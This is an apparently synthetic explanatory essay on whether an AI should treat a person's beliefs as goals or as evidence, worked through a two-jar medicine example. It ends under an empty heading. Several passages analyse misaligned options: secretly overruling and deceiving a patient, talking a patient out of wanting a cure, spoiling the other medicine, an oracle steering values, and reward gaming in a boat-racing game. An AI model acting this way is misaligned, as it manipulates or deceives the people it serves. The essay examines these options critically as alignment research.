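# Should an AI treat a person's beliefs as normative? False and contradictory beliefs in specifying what an AI should do

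## What it means for an AI to treat a belief as normative

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to act in accordance with what people want or value. One of its central problems is value specification, which covers how an AI learns what it should pursue and how its makers tell it. An AI that serves a particular person can take its aims from that person's preferences or from their beliefs, since people hold beliefs about how the world should be as well as how it is. Either way, the AI will encounter beliefs that are false, that contradict one another or that other people reject.

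A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, such as "this medicine works". A normative belief is a belief about what is good, or about how the world or people's conduct should be, such as "nobody should go without medicine". A preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes. In the rough definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers one option to another when the first is more desirable or choice-worthy for them.

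An AI treats a person's belief as normative when it uses the belief as a standard that settles what it should aim at. It could instead treat the belief as evidence, possibly misleading, of what is true or of what is good for the person. An AI can treat a belief as normative whatever the belief is about, whereas a "normative belief" is called normative because of its subject.

### Direction of fit

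The usual way to tell beliefs from desires goes back to a story in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose a list says butter and the basket holds margarine. If the list is the shopper's, he has bought the wrong thing, and rewriting the list would not fix that. If the list is the detective's, the mistake is in the list. The detective amends the list and the shopper amends the basket, as Michael Thompson puts it in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

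A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, but a desire doesn't have to. A sick person who wants to be well, for example, has no reason to stop wanting it, and some reason to see a doctor.

This works better as a picture than as a definition. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to turn it into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives something to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to last and to move the person to bring about what they want. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, replied with difficult cases. Fred is sure it will not rain, sees enormous black clouds, agrees that it looks like rain and stays sure. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but only until they start losing. Sobel and Copp's underlying objection is that the account is circular.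 An appearance does not reliably drive out a belief, because people dismiss some appearances as illusions, such as the puddles drivers seem to see on a hot dry road. A contrary belief would drive it out, but a definition of belief that mentions contrary beliefs uses the concept it is meant to define.

These are serious objections to direction of fit as an account of what beliefs and desires are. They matter less for an AI's designers, who would use direction of fit to decide which side of a mismatch to correct. Sobel and Copp accept that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms, and those norms are enough to make that decision.

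Normative beliefs are hard to classify as either beliefs or desires. "Nobody should go without medicine" has the form of a belief, and people argue over whether it is true. But someone who holds it and meets a person without medicine concludes that somebody should do something, not that the belief was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes it a kind of desire.

### Two jars

Even a plain preference usually has factual beliefs inside it. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when one cannot be sure what one's acts will lead to, makes this easy to see. Its slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To find the value of an act, take each outcome it might have, multiply the probability the person assigns to that outcome by its worth to the person,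 and add up the results:

V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × W(outcome)

P holds the person's factual beliefs, and W holds what the person cares about.

In an invented example, a patient asks an AI for jar A. The patient believes that the medicine in jar A cures with probability 0.9 and the medicine in jar B with probability 0.2. The AI knows that the true probabilities are 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. The patient values a cure at 1 and no cure at 0.

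| | By the patient's beliefs | By the true figures |
|---|---|---|
| Jar A | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |
| Jar B | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |

The patient expects to gain 0.7 by taking A instead of B but would actually lose 0.7. The error lies entirely in the probabilities, not in the patient's arithmetic or desire for a cure, so it is tempting to correct P and leave W alone. The online essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* connects that temptation with a common view that beliefs can be right or wrong but values cannot, or at least not to the same degree.

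Many preferences are like this. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. She values vaccination according to how much she expects it to reduce her risk, weighted by how bad the flu would be. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth almost nothing to her. A utility function ranks outcomes and may record how strongly she prefers one to another, so it can show that Miriam prefers being vaccinated, but not that she prefers it because of the flu. Similarly, an AI that has recorded only that the patient prefers A to B cannot distinguish the patient's wish from the patient's mistake. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do in such cases, such as whether it should help someone smoke if they value smoking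 only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health.

For the patient there are at least four things the AI could do.

- It could hand over jar A. The patient gets what they asked for and has a 0.1 chance of a cure.
- It could hand over jar B. The chance rises to 0.8, but the AI has overruled the request, and if it does so in secret it has deceived the patient as well.
- It could explain the true figures and then ask again. The result depends on how far the patient trusts the AI. A patient who gives the AI's figures the same weight as their own ends up at 0.5 for both jars and has no preference at all.
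- It could try to make A work, for instance by improving the medicine in the jar until it cures as often as the patient thinks.

Explaining may itself change the preference that the AI then follows. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this is the normal case, because people's preferences are not fixed but partly constructed as they deal with an AI. An AI that scores well on satisfying expressed preferences may be respecting the patient, or it may have shaped what the patient came to want, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Outside an invented example, the AI also has only its own estimates, which may be worse than the patient's.

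### A standard or a piece of evidence

If an AI treats the factual belief "A cures" as a standard, it has a reason to make A work. The online essay *Belief alignment* proposes treating all of a person's beliefs this way, to some degree. The AI would be using the detective's list as though it were the shopper's. In this case the result might be good, since an improved jar A, at 0.9, beats jar B, at 0.8. But the patient also believes that B cures only one time in five, and an AI that treated that belief as a standard would have a reason to spoil jar B. Improving A would be worthwhile because of the cure, not because it made the patient's belief true.

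The same belief is useful as evidence, because the patient may have taken A before or may know something about their own body that the trials missed. The AI should weigh the patient's 0.9 against whatever else it knows, and in the example the other evidence outweighs it.

An AI can also treat normative beliefs in either way. Suppose the patient believes that nobody should take medicine made from animals. If the AI treats this belief as a standard, it offers no such medicine and doesn't consider whether the belief is correct. If it treats the belief as evidence, it counts the belief as one sign that such medicines are wrong, or that taking one would be bad for this patient, but it might still conclude otherwise. Most people would probably want an AI to treat their moral beliefs as standards and their beliefs about dosage as evidence.

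Welfare economics draws a similar distinction. Cost-benefit analysis treats what people are willing to pay as a sign of what they prefer, and measures their welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people who care only about their own good can still prefer the worse option because they are mistaken about the facts, so welfare cannot simply be getting what one prefers. They keep the economists' method but justify it on the grounds that preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. The patient with the jars meets only the first condition. Hausman (2012) maintains this view in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*.

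Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that treating preferences as evidence does not yet fully solve the problem. The remaining difficulty for an AI is practical, because this approach helps only if the AI can tell when a person is a good judge, and the request "jar A, please" sounds the same whether or not they are.

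### Gabriel's six targets

The best-known survey of what an AI might follow is by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he examined six candidates, mostly with one person and one AI in mind, and found fault with all of them as they stood. A person's beliefs enter at a different point in each candidate.

An AI aligned with *instructions* does what the person tells it to do. The patient asks for jar A and gets it, because their false belief had already shaped the request before the AI received it. Gabriel worries that such an AI may take instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly what he asked for. An AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

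*Expressed intentions* are meant to solve that problem by having the AI do what the person means. But the patient intends both to get well and to do so using jar A, and these two parts of the intention conflict. The AI cannot work out which part to keep by understanding language better. Gabriel grants that intentions can be misinformed even when the person expresses them clearly.

*Revealed preferences* are those that a person's behaviour shows. A patient might reach for jar A because they want a cure and think A provides one, or because they like the taste. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals fit any given behaviour, so an AI cannot choose between them without making controversial assumptions about how rational people are. He adds that people prefer things that harm them, sometimes because they do not know about the harm. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he also notes that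 people scale down their hopes to suit their circumstances. Those who have had little may want little because they wrongly believe they are entitled to no more. Behaviour can therefore conceal a faulty normative belief, such as one about what a person is owed, as easily as a faulty factual one.

An AI that follows a person's *informed preferences*, what the person would want if rational and informed, uses the true figures in the formula and arrives at jar B. An AI that follows the patient's *interests* also arrives at B, but because health is good for the patient whether or not the patient cares about it. The interests approach treats beliefs as evidence. Researchers can compare what people believe contributes to their well-being with data on what makes lives go well.

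That leaves *values*, where the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel concedes that in practice an AI would follow "some set of beliefs about value, not … value itself". He gives two kinds of reason for accepting this. First, people's beliefs may track real facts about what is good, which is a reason to use them as evidence. Second, even if there are no such facts, shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate and stay stable, so it may be prudent for an AI to go along with them, which is much closer to using them as a standard. But earlier in the article he warns that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or already believe, because they "could be mistaken". Both points seem right, so the AI has only beliefs about value to go on but cannot take them at face value. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles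 that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and giving instructions, preferences and interests a place within those principles.

Researchers have largely accepted the criticism and carried on using preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Gabriel's list and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and only 9% started from principles. They drew the papers from work that cites four well-known articles on training AI with human feedback or building AI assistants. This tilted the sample towards preferences, so the share of papers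 using them may be lower across all alignment research.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing preferences entirely as the target of alignment. AI systems would instead follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate those standards. The AI with the two jars would then ask what a good pharmacist does when a customer asks for the wrong medicine. That is a sensible question, but the negotiators will bring their own normative beliefs to the answer.

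### Where beliefs cause trouble

The example of the two jars shows the simplest problem, a false belief. A fact settles whether the belief is true, and someone who learns that fact can correct the figures.

Contradictory beliefs pose a harder problem. Suppose the patient says A has a 0.9 chance of working but, when asked separately, says it has a 0.4 chance of failing. The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. The second answer implies that A has only a 0.6 chance of working, so if the patient gives B a 0.7 chance, the first answer favors jar A and the second favors jar B. The AI can see that the answers conflict without any medical knowledge, but "follow the patient's beliefs" no longer determines which jar it should choose. Normative beliefs can conflict in the same way, as when the doctor has prescribed B and the patient believes both that people should do what their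 doctor says and that nobody should tell them what to swallow.

Other people may also disagree with the patient. If the patient's daughter believes that A is useless, trial results could settle the disagreement. But she may instead accept all of the patient's figures and believe that the last jar of A should go to a sicker patient down the hall, which no trial will settle. Gabriel warns that if an AI automatically counts people's views about others' sexuality and private behaviour, it can end up restricting the freedom of people who never shared those views.

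## The proposal to make everything a person believes a standard for the AI

The proposal to treat all of a person's beliefs as standards, including false ones, comes from *Belief alignment*, a short, non-technical post that the user hnowak published on 1 April 2018 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. At the time, hnowak had found no fuller treatment of the idea and asked readers for references.

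### Why beliefs rather than behaviour

The post first argues against giving an AI a copy of a person's reward function, which scores outcomes. Researchers can try to infer this function from the person's behaviour. If this succeeded, hnowak argues, the AI would want what the person wants, such as money, control over its own life and ice cream, and would also inherit the person's biases, selfishness and laziness.

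The ice cream objection counts against an AI that imitates people but not against one that serves them. An AI can learn that someone likes ice cream and try to get them some without wanting any itself.

A better argument is that people fall short of their own values and then regret it, excuse it or ignore it. A smoker may say they ought to quit and then buy another pack. An AI guided by the smoker's behaviour would fetch cigarettes, while one guided by the stated belief would help the smoker stop. In hnowak's view, an AI that served what people really pursue would be "extremely friendly, yet dangerous". It would encourage tendencies that people can barely control, and they might enjoy each step.

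Beliefs are also practical to use, since people can state them and a capable AI could fill in the gaps and ask when in doubt. hnowak argues that nobody can infer an intelligent agent's reward function without modelling its beliefs, because its behaviour depends on them. This is a reply to the objection that beliefs are hidden and behaviour is not. It seems right, but it is a reason to use beliefs as evidence of what a person wants, not a reason for the AI to make them come true.

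The AI would come to care about a person's beliefs through something like imprinting, in which a young animal attaches to the first moving thing it sees. It would start out knowing almost nothing, spend a long time with a human caretaker, and learn to treat whatever is connected with that person as important, including their views of right and wrong. hnowak expects such an AI to become safer as it becomes more capable, because it would understand the caretaker's wishes better.

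### The rule as a minimisation

hnowak suggests a simple rule for getting from beliefs to decisions: "Everything should be as it is believed". The AI would treat each belief as normative to a degree that depends on the belief's importance, and any departure from it as something to correct.

If a belief is false and the AI cannot change the fact, the easiest fix is to make the person understand the mistake, which hnowak thinks most people would welcome most of the time. If the belief is a wish that can be fulfilled, the AI changes the world to fit it, doing as little damage as it can by the person's own standards.

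The post concedes two difficulties. If the person is what matters most to the AI, the rule implies preserving that person as they are, but only dead people never change, so the AI's picture of the person would have to include their capacity to grow, learn and change their mind. The rule also provides no way to weigh different kinds of drawbacks, especially where people have no clear preference and might decide according to their mood.

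The post contains no mathematics, but the rule has a natural form as a minimisation. Let a be the changes the AI makes to the world and b the changes it makes to the person's mind. The AI chooses a and b to make this total as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ × gapᵢ(a, b) + cost(a) + cost(b)

Here wᵢ is the importance of belief i, and gapᵢ is the mismatch that remains between that belief and the world after both sets of changes.

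### The two jars again

The patient believes that jar A has a 0.9 chance of curing them and jar B a 0.2 chance, but the true chances are 0.1 and 0.8. The patient also believes "I should be well". Suppose each factual belief has a weight of 1 and the belief about being well has a weight of 10. The gap for a factual belief is the difference between the patient's estimate and the true chance, and the gap for being well is the chance that the patient stays ill.

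If the AI does nothing, the patient takes jar A and the total is 0.8 + 0.6 + 10 × 0.9 = 10.4. Three changes would reduce this total. In each of the last three columns below, one change has a penalty of 1 and the other two have a penalty of 6 each.

| Change | Weighted mismatch left | Total if explaining is cheap | Total if improving A is cheap | Total if persuasion is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
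| Explain the true figures, so that the patient takes B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | **3** | 8 | 8 |
| Improve jar A until it cures with probability 0.9 | 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.6 | 7.6 | **2.6** | 7.6 |
| Talk the patient out of wanting a cure | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | **2.4** |

Any combination of changes costs at least 7, so the AI never chooses one here. Only the costs differ between columns, while the patient's beliefs and their weights stay the same. Yet the AI corrects the patient in one column, improves the medicine in another, and leaves the patient ill and content in the last. If every change cost 3, the AI would again talk the patient out of wanting a cure, because that leaves the least mismatch.

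Giving the wish a greater weight makes this worse. Suppose being well has a weight of 100. Explaining now leaves a mismatch of 20 and improving jar A leaves 10.6, but talking the patient out of the wish still leaves 1.4. Even where explaining takes little effort, the AI now does best by both explaining the figures and removing the wish, for a total of 7. The AI gains more from removing the wish when the patient cares more about getting well. Persuasion might also be harder when someone cares more, so the effort needed would rise with the weight, but that would protect only patients who are hard to persuade.

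A defender of the rule could say that the patient surely also believes that nobody should talk them out of wanting to be well, but the AI could first talk them out of that belief too. If the belief is added to the original list with a weight of 8, persuasion comes to 10.4 in the last column, and improving jar A wins at 7.6. But if the AI removes the belief first, and doing so adds only 1 in place of the 8, persuasion comes to 3.4. To rule persuasion out, the designers would need a limit on the AI's methods that does not depend on what the patient currently believes. The flexible picture of the person that hnowak asks for does not supply one, because losing the wish for a cure is a change of mind just as a correction is.

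Once the AI has improved jar A, the patient's low opinion of jar B still leaves a mismatch of 0.6. The minimisation therefore also favours spoiling B, if the act of spoiling it adds less than 0.6 to the total being minimised. Having the AI avoid what the patient would consider damage does little to prevent this, because the patient thinks B is nearly worthless and would hardly miss it.

The post does not run into these cases because it considers false beliefs about facts that nobody can change, and wishes about things that the AI can change. "Jar A cures" is false, but the AI could make it true. The AI could fulfil a wish for a cure, but it could also remove the wish. This also casts doubt on hnowak's expectation that such an AI would become safer as it became more capable. Greater capability makes all of these changes easier, and the outcome depends on which one becomes easier fastest. An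 AI whose persuasion improves faster than its medicine moves towards the outcomes in the last column.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed a theory with a similar structure, called active inference. It describes an agent as continually predicting what it will observe and reducing the error in its predictions. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) points out that the agent can do this either by revising its prediction or by acting to make its observations match the prediction. To get useful behaviour, researchers give the agent goals in the form of prior beliefs about what it will observe.

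Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 16. The prediction error is 4 degrees whether the 20 was an estimate or a goal. If it was an estimate, they revise it to 16, but if it was a goal, they keep it and turn on the heating.

In the second case, as *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) describes it, perception cannot meet the expectation, so the agent must act to satisfy it, and the expectation in effect encodes a desire. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) proposes the word "expectance" to cover both beliefs and desires. Ordinary English doesn't always separate the two either, since "I'll be home by six" can be a forecast or a plan.

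This looks like support for hnowak, because a single quantity, mismatch, drives both learning and action. In working models, however, researchers keep the two kinds of expectation apart. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, examine how an agent scores its plans. One part of the score is the risk:

risk = D_KL[ Q(state | plan) ‖ P*(state) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Q represents the agent's beliefs about where a plan will lead, which the agent updates as it learns. P* represents where the agent should end up, and it stays fixed in the standard model. Designers have to specify P* in advance because these agents cannot in general learn what they should do. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on agency in AI systems, also separates the two, matching Q to belief and P*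 to desire, which have opposite directions of fit.

The theory expresses goals as beliefs, but somebody still has to decide which beliefs are goals. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying P* amounts to designing a reward function. For an AI serving a person, specifying P* is therefore the same problem as value specification.

Their experiment also shows how reducing mismatch can go wrong. They trained ten agents of each of four types to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with 200 attempts of five steps each. Some agents had a hard goal, with nearly all the probability in P* on one square, and others had a soft goal that spread it over several. Half of the agents also had an intermediate goal for each step. Agents with hard goals and intermediate goals all succeeded from the eighth attempt on. Without intermediate goals, at least 60% of the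 agents succeeded on most attempts, but success fell sharply around the fiftieth.

Torresan and colleagues attribute the problem to uncertainty. On a familiar route, the agent confidently predicts that it will pass through squares that are not the goal, and these predictions differ greatly from P*. On a route it has seldom tried, its predictions spread over many squares, perhaps including the goal, so they differ less from P*. Agents therefore sometimes rated unfamiliar routes that missed the goal higher than familiar routes that reached it.

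A measure of mismatch can thus reward vagueness, and so can hnowak's rule. If the AI confused the patient until both figures reached 0.5, the two factual gaps would halve, from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.3. The patient would have learned nothing and would no longer have a reason to choose one jar over the other.

Some active inference agents do learn their goals. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that find out which outcomes they can achieve and come to prefer those, and notes that such an agent may settle into behaviour that minimises reward as it is usually scored. This is the case in the last row of the table, but without a persuader. A patient who has been ill for years may come to treat illness as normal, so that the mismatch disappears while the patient is still ill.

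### What it costs to change a mind

The minimisation needs a figure for the cost of changing someone's beliefs, and the choice of that figure decides a great deal. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, offer a formula for it, built on the mathematics of active inference. They suggest that a person who starts with belief p and sees some evidence moves to the belief q that maximises

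U(q, evidence) − λ × D_KL[ q ‖ p ]

U is the value to the person of holding the new belief. It can include how well the belief fits the evidence, weighted by α, as well as comfort, status and acceptance by others. The second term is the cost of moving away from the old belief. People believe whatever suits them when λ is close to zero, and nothing changes their minds when it is very large.

For a yes-or-no question, with a benefit that grows in proportion to one's confidence in "yes", the maximum has a simple form:

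new log-odds = old log-odds + (u + α × ln LR) / λ

The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q / (1 − q)). u is the benefit of being certain of "yes". LR is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no.

Suppose the patient starts with a probability of 0.9 that jar A will cure them, then sees trial results that are 81 times more probable if it won't. With u = 0 and both α and λ at 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, and the patient's probability falls to 0.1. If believing in jar A is worth 2 to the patient (u = 2), perhaps because the whole family trusts it, the probability falls only to 0.45. If instead u is 0 but λ is 4, it falls only to 0.75. With the same λ, evidence about jar B that would take an ordinary Bayesian from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the patient's probability only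 to 0.33, so the patient would still ask for jar A after hearing everything the AI knows.

Hyland and Albarracin simulated such agents and reproduced some familiar patterns. For example, two agents that started with the same belief and saw the same evidence, but preferred opposite conclusions, ended up with very different beliefs when λ and α were low. This shows that the formula can produce such behaviour, but they accept that much of the testing on people remains to be done. They do cite experiments for the social part of the formula. In one set of studies, US partisans greatly overestimated the backlash they would face from their own side for dissenting, and prompting people to think about their past loyalty to the group reduced this worry. An AI might similarly help the patient by pointing out, if it is true, that the family would not mind.

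Hyland and Albarracin also recommend changing beliefs gradually, and the patient's case shows why their penalty term favours this. Going from 0.9 to 0.1 in one step has a divergence of 1.76. Going from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1 has divergences of 0.51 and 0.37, which total 0.88, half as much.

That is useful advice for explaining trial results to a frightened person. But Hyland and Albarracin describe the method as leading people towards "desired beliefs", and the cost term does not depend on whether those beliefs are true or on who desires them. The same small steps could lead the patient to believe that a cure is not worth having. A better account of how hard it is to change a mind would make the minimisation more realistic, but the option in the last row of the table would be just as available.

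### Changing beliefs while leaving values alone

One repair is to let the AI change a person's factual beliefs but not their values. In *Oracle AI* (2015), Stuart Armstrong suggested something close to this for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its designers would require it to make people's beliefs about a question as accurate as possible while keeping their values fixed or very nearly fixed.

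Armstrong was trying to stop an oracle from misleading people to achieve its own goals. Requiring strict accuracy is not enough, since an answer given as the positions of atoms could be perfectly accurate and useless to a human reader. Judging the answer by how people react to it helps with that, but gives the oracle a reason to manipulate them. If the test is whether people end up with truer beliefs and unchanged values, an answer has to be understandable to pass, and one that changes people's values fails.

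This works well for the patient. The rule forbids the last row of the table, and an oracle cannot improve medicines, so the oracle explains the figures. But Armstrong adds that the suggestion is a reason to suspect that beliefs and values "will not be easy to distinguish". If they were easy to tell apart, a safe oracle would be much closer than it seems.

The patient wants jar A before the explanation and jar B afterwards. An oracle that counted "wants jar A" as a value would have to keep the truth from them. To avoid this, the oracle has to know that the patient wants the jar only for the cure, which it can't learn from the request alone.

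Even a value that does not rest on a mistake can change when a person learns something true. Suppose the patient asks how the makers tested jar B, learns that they used animals, and starts to care about animals. An oracle that must keep values fixed would have to withhold the answer or phrase it so that it didn't affect the patient's values, and many people would resent that more than the change. Allowing changes that come from true information would avoid this, but the oracle could then steer people's values by choosing which truths to tell and in what order.

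People also have beliefs about what they want. The forum post *propositional alignment* suggests that these beliefs usually follow from actual wants, but that someone who convinces themselves for long enough that they want something may slowly come to want it. The post gives no evidence for this impression. If it is right, correcting a patient who says "I don't really want to be well" could change what the patient wants as well as what they believe they want, so the oracle could not treat the two separately.

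In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one commenter asked why anyone should think that people have values, meaning a function in the brain that assigns a number to each state of the world. Someone replied that brains contain no such function, but that people have many preferences that stay stable from day to day and that they can to some extent trade off against probabilities, which is enough to speak of values approximately. That seems reasonable for ordinary purposes. But an oracle would need a measure of values to hold fixed, and an approximate measure leaves things out. If the measure recorded that a patient wants to be well and wants to spare their family expense, but not how they weigh one against the other, the oracle could shift that balance and still satisfy the rule.

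## Separating what a person believes from what the person wants

Armstrong's oracle had to tell a person's beliefs from their values so that it could correct the beliefs and leave the values alone. A related position sets the same task for an AI that acts on a person's behalf. The AI should take over what the person wants, but not the person's mistakes about the facts. In the expected-value formula, it keeps the patient's W and puts its own probabilities in place of the patient's:

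choose the act with the highest Σ P_AI(outcome | act) × W_person(outcome)

Jar A scores 0.1 and jar B scores 0.8 by the true figures, so the AI gives the patient jar B. It has no reason to spoil jar B to match the patient's low opinion of it, because the calculation no longer includes that opinion.

The case for this position is that people mostly hold factual beliefs as a means to something else. Someone who tells a plumber to replace the boiler, when only a fuse has blown, wants a warm house. They would be annoyed to be charged for a boiler they didn't need. Likewise, the patient asked for jar A to get well.

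But the AI has to find out what the patient wants, which it can't do while ignoring what the patient believes. Suppose it assumes that the patient knows the true figures. If a cure is worth w to the patient, asking for jar A makes sense only if 0.1w is greater than 0.8w, which requires w to be negative. The AI would conclude that the patient wants to stay ill. To avoid this, it has to infer the patient's beliefs and wants together.

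### Inferring both at once

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a method for separating what a person believes from what the person wants. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Such methods usually assume that people choose the best action apart from random errors. But a false belief produces the same error every time, and a method that assumes errors are random will eventually misinterpret this one as a preference.

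The method starts with a model of how a person with given wants and beliefs would behave. The person picks each act with a probability that rises with how good the act looks to them:

P(act) ∝ exp(α × expected value of the act)

If α is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they always choose the act that looks best. Evans and colleagues then add two kinds of fault. The person's beliefs may be wrong, although they update them by Bayes' rule when they see something new. The person may also be inconsistent over time, because a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its worth. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (which counts for $3.44) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23). On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. A "sophisticated" person foresees such changes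 and plans around them, while a "naive" person doesn't.

The next step is to run the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(description | choices) ∝ P(choices | description) × P(description)

The model describes a person by their wants, their beliefs, their discount rate, how random their choices are, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. The computer goes through a grid of possible descriptions and calculates how likely the observed choices would be under each one.

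To apply the same procedure to the jars, suppose α is 5 and the AI considers three descriptions of the patient, all equally likely at the start. The patient first asks for jar A rather than jar B. The AI then offers a choice between jar B and a jar that holds A's medicine without its flavour, and the patient picks the flavourless jar.

| Description of the patient | After the first choice | After both choices |
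|---|---|---|
| Thinks A works, wants a cure | 49% | 97% |
| Knows the true figures, wants a cure | 1% | less than 1% |
| Knows the true figures, wants a cure and likes A's taste (worth 1.4) | 49% | 3% |

After the first choice, the AI has almost ruled out the well-informed patient who wants only a cure, but it can't tell whether the choice came from a mistaken belief or a preference. Using its own probabilities and averaging over the three descriptions, it scores jar A at 0.79 and jar B at 0.80. The sensible thing at this point is to find out more. After the second choice, jar A falls to 0.14 and jar B stays at 0.80.

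Evans and colleagues give examples of people looking for lunch on a small map. One diner sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. The model infers either that the diner behaves very randomly or that the diner is naive, values the cafe more and gives in to temptation. A second diner reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. This diner may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the diner may instead have wanted noodles, not known about the closure and settled for the cafe. Both explanations fit the same route, but only the second involves a false belief.

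### The comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of people who saw the same maps, because the diners were invented and had no real preferences to check against.

In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the diner had accurate beliefs and had already seen the diner choose the cafe twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people knew nothing about the diner's beliefs or past choices and wrote their own explanations. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation for each route. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time-inconsistency, partly because temptation explains the route only for a narrow range of values. The cafe has to be attractive enough to set out for, but not so attractive that the diner walks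 past the donuts.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without time-inconsistency would have inferred a preference for donuts. This result is the most striking of the three but also the weakest, because the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, which doesn't rule out an even split. The experiment is better evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they can identify the diner's real preference.

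Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because judges with a mistaken idea of why others eat donuts would agree with a model that makes the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

### Basic and instrumental values

As Miriam's wish for the vaccine showed, an AI also needs to know why a person wants something. De Font-Reaulx therefore distinguishes what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means, and gives a formula for the total value of an outcome o:

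V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the worth of the outcome in itself, and each xᵢ is something else it might affect. In its simple form, the impact is a difference between two expected values:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)]

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and doesn't care about vaccination in itself. She believes the vaccine will cut her risk of flu from 0.2 to 0.05. Her expected value is then −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without it, so vaccination is worth 1.5 to her. If the AI knows that this year's vaccine is a poor match and cuts the risk only to 0.18, it can redo the calculation with its own figures and find that vaccination is worth 0.2 to her. Her basic value, avoiding the flu, is the same in both calculations.

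The probabilities should reflect what the vaccine causes, not what is only correlated with it. If hospital staff are more likely to be vaccinated and also more likely to catch the flu, the raw figures could make the vaccine look harmful. de Font-Reaulx deals with this by asking what would follow if someone intervened to make the outcome happen.

This structure appeals to de Font-Reaulx mainly because it makes people's attitudes easier to predict. People never get to show how they feel about most of the things an AI might do. Few have ever found a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone who knows that a person values their health can predict how that person would feel about one. An AI that knew a person's basic values could work out their other attitudes, including those to technologies or catastrophes that nobody has encountered before.

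De Font-Reaulx's example of a misinformed smoker shows how separating beliefs from wants affects what an AI would do. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 2 and serious illness is worth −20. The smoker believes that smoking raises the chance of illness by 0.01, which makes it worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If the true increase is 0.3, it is worth 2 − 6 = −4, and an AI using its own probabilities would not help the smoker smoke. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the AI should follow what the smoker in fact wants or what they would have wanted with more accurate beliefs. The formula doesn't determine which, because 1.8 and −4 are correct answers to different questions, and deciding which should guide the AI is a moral choice.

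The AI must also work out why a person smokes, because people can buy the same cigarettes for different reasons. De Font-Reaulx's smoker needs information. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, who may already know the risks and needs help with temptation. A third person may know the risks and think the pleasure is worth them.

### Different minds behind the same choice

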